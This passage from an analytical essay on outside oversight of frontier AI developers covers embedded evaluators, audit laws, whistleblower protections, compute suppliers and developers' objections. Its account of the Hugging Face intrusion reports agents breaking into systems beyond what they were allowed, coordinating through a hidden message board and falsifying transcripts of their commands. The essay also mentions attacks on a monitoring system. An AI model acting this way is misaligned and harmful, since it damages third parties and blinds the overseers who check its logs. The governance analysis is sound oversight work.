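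The directors got much of their evidence from inside the company. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the supporting material came from one colleague, chief technology officer Mira Murati. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The board therefore had a source besides Altman, but a narrow one, and it heard the accusations without his response.

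A law firm hired by OpenAI later reviewed the dismissal. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders cannot weigh the firm's evidence against Toner's account. Both accounts could be partly right, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive over many largely unrelated omissions.

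OpenAI's directors now have more formal power. Under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the board's safety and security committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. This is a form of own-motion review, but it still works only if the committee learns of a problem in time.

Anthropic's policy requires it to give complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. Someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer must be available to receive these complaints, and the recipients must include a board member if a complaint concerns that officer. An employee who sees that a risk report omits a bad result can therefore reach the board without management's help. But those 200 employees can notice an omission only if some of them saw the original result.

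Under OpenAI's earlier agreements with Microsoft, its board alone would decide whether it had built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's research.

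OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration. It offered no comparable protection if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it, because the announced terms let the panel verify a declaration but gave it no power to investigate without one. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that the payments run until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. This removed much of OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI too soon, but also left it with less reason to declare AGI at all.

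## Outside sources of information about AI systems

A developer's board mostly learns about a model from the managers who built it. Outside evaluators, auditors, employees, suppliers of computing power and victims of an incident may also know something about the model, and any of them could be a second source for a regulator. How much they help depends on what they can see without the developer's consent, who pays them, whom they may tell and how easily the developer could cut them off.

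### Embedded evaluators

Without the developer's consent, an outside evaluator can test only publicly available models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to the plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

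The terms took longer to settle. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main conditions. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

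Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If Anthropic refused permission, the public might not be able to tell whether a review had been blocked or was unfinished. Letting every evaluator announce that a review exists and that the company has refused to release it would fix this without exposing any secrets.

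Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, which was separate from the embedded programme. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, similar to the list of privileged documents in a lawsuit.

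Funding is another difficulty for outside evaluators. METR relies on donations and accepts no fees, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate models. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has some interest in AI's good reputation.

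The developers also choose their evaluators, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment there. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work, what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. A common fund that assigned evaluators to companies would remove the developer's choice, but six people who must understand a frontier developer's systems are harder to replace at random than a pollution auditor.

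US regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and a bank cannot make them leave because the law gives them access to its books. METR's team, by contrast, works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, no regulator could make it let the team back in, though the public would presumably notice and lose some trust in the company.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion

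After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the limits of the inquiry.

OpenAI restricted it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said this period began when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents later used as a message board, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own account and the agents' transcripts support the end date, but checking the start date was outside the agreed scope.

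The two sides also agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded everything else, including:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, or the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else;
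- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

The dates suit a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but not of when OpenAI should have acted. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. This information comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators could not check it. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but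 barely touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation that traces misbehaviour back to particular training runs could take weeks or months, while a narrower one gives the public basic facts sooner. This is a good reason to leave the causes in training for later, but a weaker reason to exclude the May warnings, since a list of who learned what, and when, would probably have been much shorter than the transcripts the investigators read.

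Wijk and colleagues also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They could not search its systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They confirmed that the final set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity, and they revised their report substantially. OpenAI cooperated well, but a less willing company could have withheld the additional transcripts.

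The agents had tampered with some of this evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, they had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. An outside reviewer who relies on a developer's logs therefore has to worry about both the company and the AI system that helped write the logs.

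The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their choices in drafting and negotiating redactions. An investigator who wants to be let in again has a weaker version of the motive of an auditor who hopes to be rehired, and refusing payment does not remove it.

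### Audit laws and the White House accord

A legal duty to undergo audits would make reviewers' access depend less on companies' goodwill. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies.

Illinois's SB 315, one of the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues trace to California's example, goes further by providing for annual audits from 2028. The yearly interval matters less than it would for a dam inspection, because an auditor can look back through records. If a company used a model internally for six weeks in spring and the auditor arrived in October, the auditor could still read the spring logs, provided the company had kept them and the auditor knew to ask. Charnock and colleagues, citing *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), point out that unannounced internal models could account for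 a disproportionate share of a developer's risk. An audit that starts from the company's list of released products would miss these models.

California's 2026 measures, AB 1405 on AI auditors and SB 813 on independent verification, focus more on reviewers than on companies. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that could certify developers who applied. Rules like these can make audits more trustworthy, but they do little about developers that would rather not be audited, which is the problem Illinois's annual requirement addresses.

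The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a promise with no legal force, signed by President Trump and the heads of six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with outside "auditors or evaluators". That commitment is loose, because an auditor who tests a company against a fixed standard does a different job from an evaluator who studies one model. Anthropic's announcement about METR mentions the accord alongside Anthropic's own earlier commitment, so a company may be able to satisfy both with one arrangement.

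| | Must the developer have an audit? | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | It breaks the law |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 (2025 versions) | No, they regulate or approve the reviewers | Nothing under these measures |
| White House accord | It has promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator | It breaks a voluntary promise |

An audit is also only as strict as the standard it uses. If the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

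Federal law could end the state audits before they begin. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to The Decoder, and Amodei has since called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft federal bill that leaked from the company would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei opposed broad federal override in a later essay, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. How much of a state's audit law would survive depends on the wording of a bill that Congress has not passed.

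### Employees

Employees are the best-placed source of information about a model that never leaves the company, because a developer can refuse outside evaluators but cannot train a model without some of its staff seeing it. Employees also have the most to lose by disclosing that information, since the developer pays their salaries and often gives them shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public.

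SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

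Critics think the act covers too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. For example, an engineer who maintains a store of software packages might notice that AI agents are leaving one another messages in it. Assessing catastrophic risk is not part of her job, so the act probably does not protect her, and it would not protect a contractor in the same position. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. That helps her if the agents have hacked another company, but much less if she has only seen that they have a dangerous ability, because possessing a dangerous model is not illegal.

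Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and they can report to an authority without first complaining internally. The European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous online channel for such reports. The directive protects people who go to the press only in narrower cases, such as when the authority failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. It works through the laws of EU countries, so an engineer fired by a US company in San Francisco may struggle to use it.

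US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would also stop employers from making staff sign these rights away. OpenAI's exit documents had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024 after press reports.

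A developer can also keep employees from reporting a result by letting fewer of them see it, and no whistleblower law prevents that. Employees who do speak up help a regulator most when they can identify a document. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His statement attracted wide attention but gave regulators nothing specific to demand. A sentence such as "ask for the March test of the unreleased model" would be less dramatic and far more useful. The inspector general's letter helped the House committee in this way in 2019.

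### Cloud and chip suppliers

Most developers rent at least some of their computing power, and the companies that supply it must know roughly how much they supply. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a run on 30,000 chips would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the US state laws after about 96 days. The cloud provider can tell without the developer's permission that one customer kept 30,000 chips busy for three months, because it can see the electricity they used and the amount of data moving between them.

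A cloud provider generally cannot see what a customer used its chips for. The same machines could have trained one large model or ten small ones, or answered questions from millions of users. Patterns in network traffic can help distinguish training from ordinary use, but the provider's contract usually stops it from looking at the customer's data. A chip maker knows even less, only how many chips it sold and perhaps where they went.

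US officials have tried twice to use this information. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal left out American customers, so it would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic. In September 2024, under President Biden's 2023 order, the department proposed that developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and that companies report large clusters of chips. The Biden administration had not completed either rule when President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

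A developer could avoid a supplier's report by dividing the work among providers. If three providers each supplied 10,000 of the chips, each would see only a third of the 10²⁶ operations. Training one model across distant data centres is technically harder, but a regulator would need to combine the providers' reports to notice it. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report it. thezvi also mentions that Anthropic has its own chip design team. An outside vendor would learn nothing from chips designed by such a team, although some factory would still have to make them.

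Suppliers of computing power may not want to report, either. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three sell computing power to the companies they have backed.

Even a perfect record of computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. Better training methods get more from the same number of operations, and a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can become much more capable than its training suggests if it gets more computing power while it works on a problem. They want developers to disclose what share of that later computing goes to internal models. A cloud provider could not supply this figure, because a chip running a secret model for 40 engineers looks much the same as a chip running the public one. Suppliers are most useful for telling a regulator which companies to ask,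 the part of the jurisdiction problem that registration laws leave unsolved when a company fails to register.

### Injured parties

A victim can inspect its own systems without anyone's consent, pays for its own investigation, and may usually tell anyone what it finds. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July intrusion because it had these advantages.

Victims often cannot identify who harmed them, as Hugging Face could not until OpenAI came forward. The developer may also say nothing. In May, agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Suppose AI agents break into 100 organisations, half of them notice, and a fifth of those can trace the intrusion to a developer. The public could learn of ten cases from the victims, or fewer if some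 accept settlements that require silence.

Victims can't report a capability that nobody has used yet. If an unreleased model could design a dangerous virus, the people at risk would have no damage to examine and no reason to look for any. The same applies to a model that speeds up its developer's research. Only someone with access to the model or its test results can disclose these capabilities before they cause harm.

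### How the sources compare

| Source | What it can see without the developer's consent | Who pays | Whom it may tell | How it could be cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators and invited investigators | Released models only | Donors, the developer or the evaluator's own firm | The public, subject to redactions or approval | The developer ends or narrows access |
| Auditors | Whatever a law obliges the developer to show | Usually the developer | Whoever the law or contract names | The developer picks a milder auditor, or a federal law overrides the duty |
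| Employees | Whatever their work requires | The developer | In California, certain officials and colleagues; more widely in the EU | Dismissal, restrictive contracts or fewer people in the know |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Quantity of chips, time and power | The developer, as a customer | Officials, if a law requires it | The developer owns its data centres or divides the work |
| Injured parties | Damage to their own systems | Themselves | Almost anyone | They never notice, or they settle |

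Employees and victims tend to miss different things, so hearing from both is more useful than having two evaluators read the same transcripts. The EU's scientific panel could combine several of these sources in an alert to the Commission.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry that giving outsiders access will make their systems less secure. Each additional person with access is another target for thieves, and a published account of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the second risk but give examples of outsiders improving security. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found previously unknown weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways around unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and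 the companies then strengthened those safeguards. These examples support giving access to a few trusted people, but not publishing the details.

Trade secrets are harder to accommodate, because the same fact can matter to both competitors and safety reviewers. How a company divides its computing power between research and customers shows how far it has automated its work, but it could also alert a rival to a new model months before release, and the rival might speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing some details after a short delay, in addition to confidential reports. Where the figures stay confidential, the public has to trust the people who saw them, so it matters more who chose those people.

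Cost is the weakest of the three objections for the largest companies. Complex tests of AI agents are expensive and hard to run reliably, but developers already run many of them before a release. Charnock and colleagues propose repeating them for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The Hugging Face inquiry used $400,000 of computing and part of the working time of nine OpenAI researchers, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. A start-up could struggle to afford the same work, so it makes sense to limit the heaviest duties to large developers, as long as size is measured by spending on computing as well as revenue.

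Developers also have reason to object because a regulator may not like what it learns, though they seldom say so. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot remove this risk, but argue that a company gains from finding problems before they cause an incident. That is true if the company would otherwise have missed them. But a company that already knows about a problem, and expects a regulator to make it stop, has a reason to keep outsiders away.
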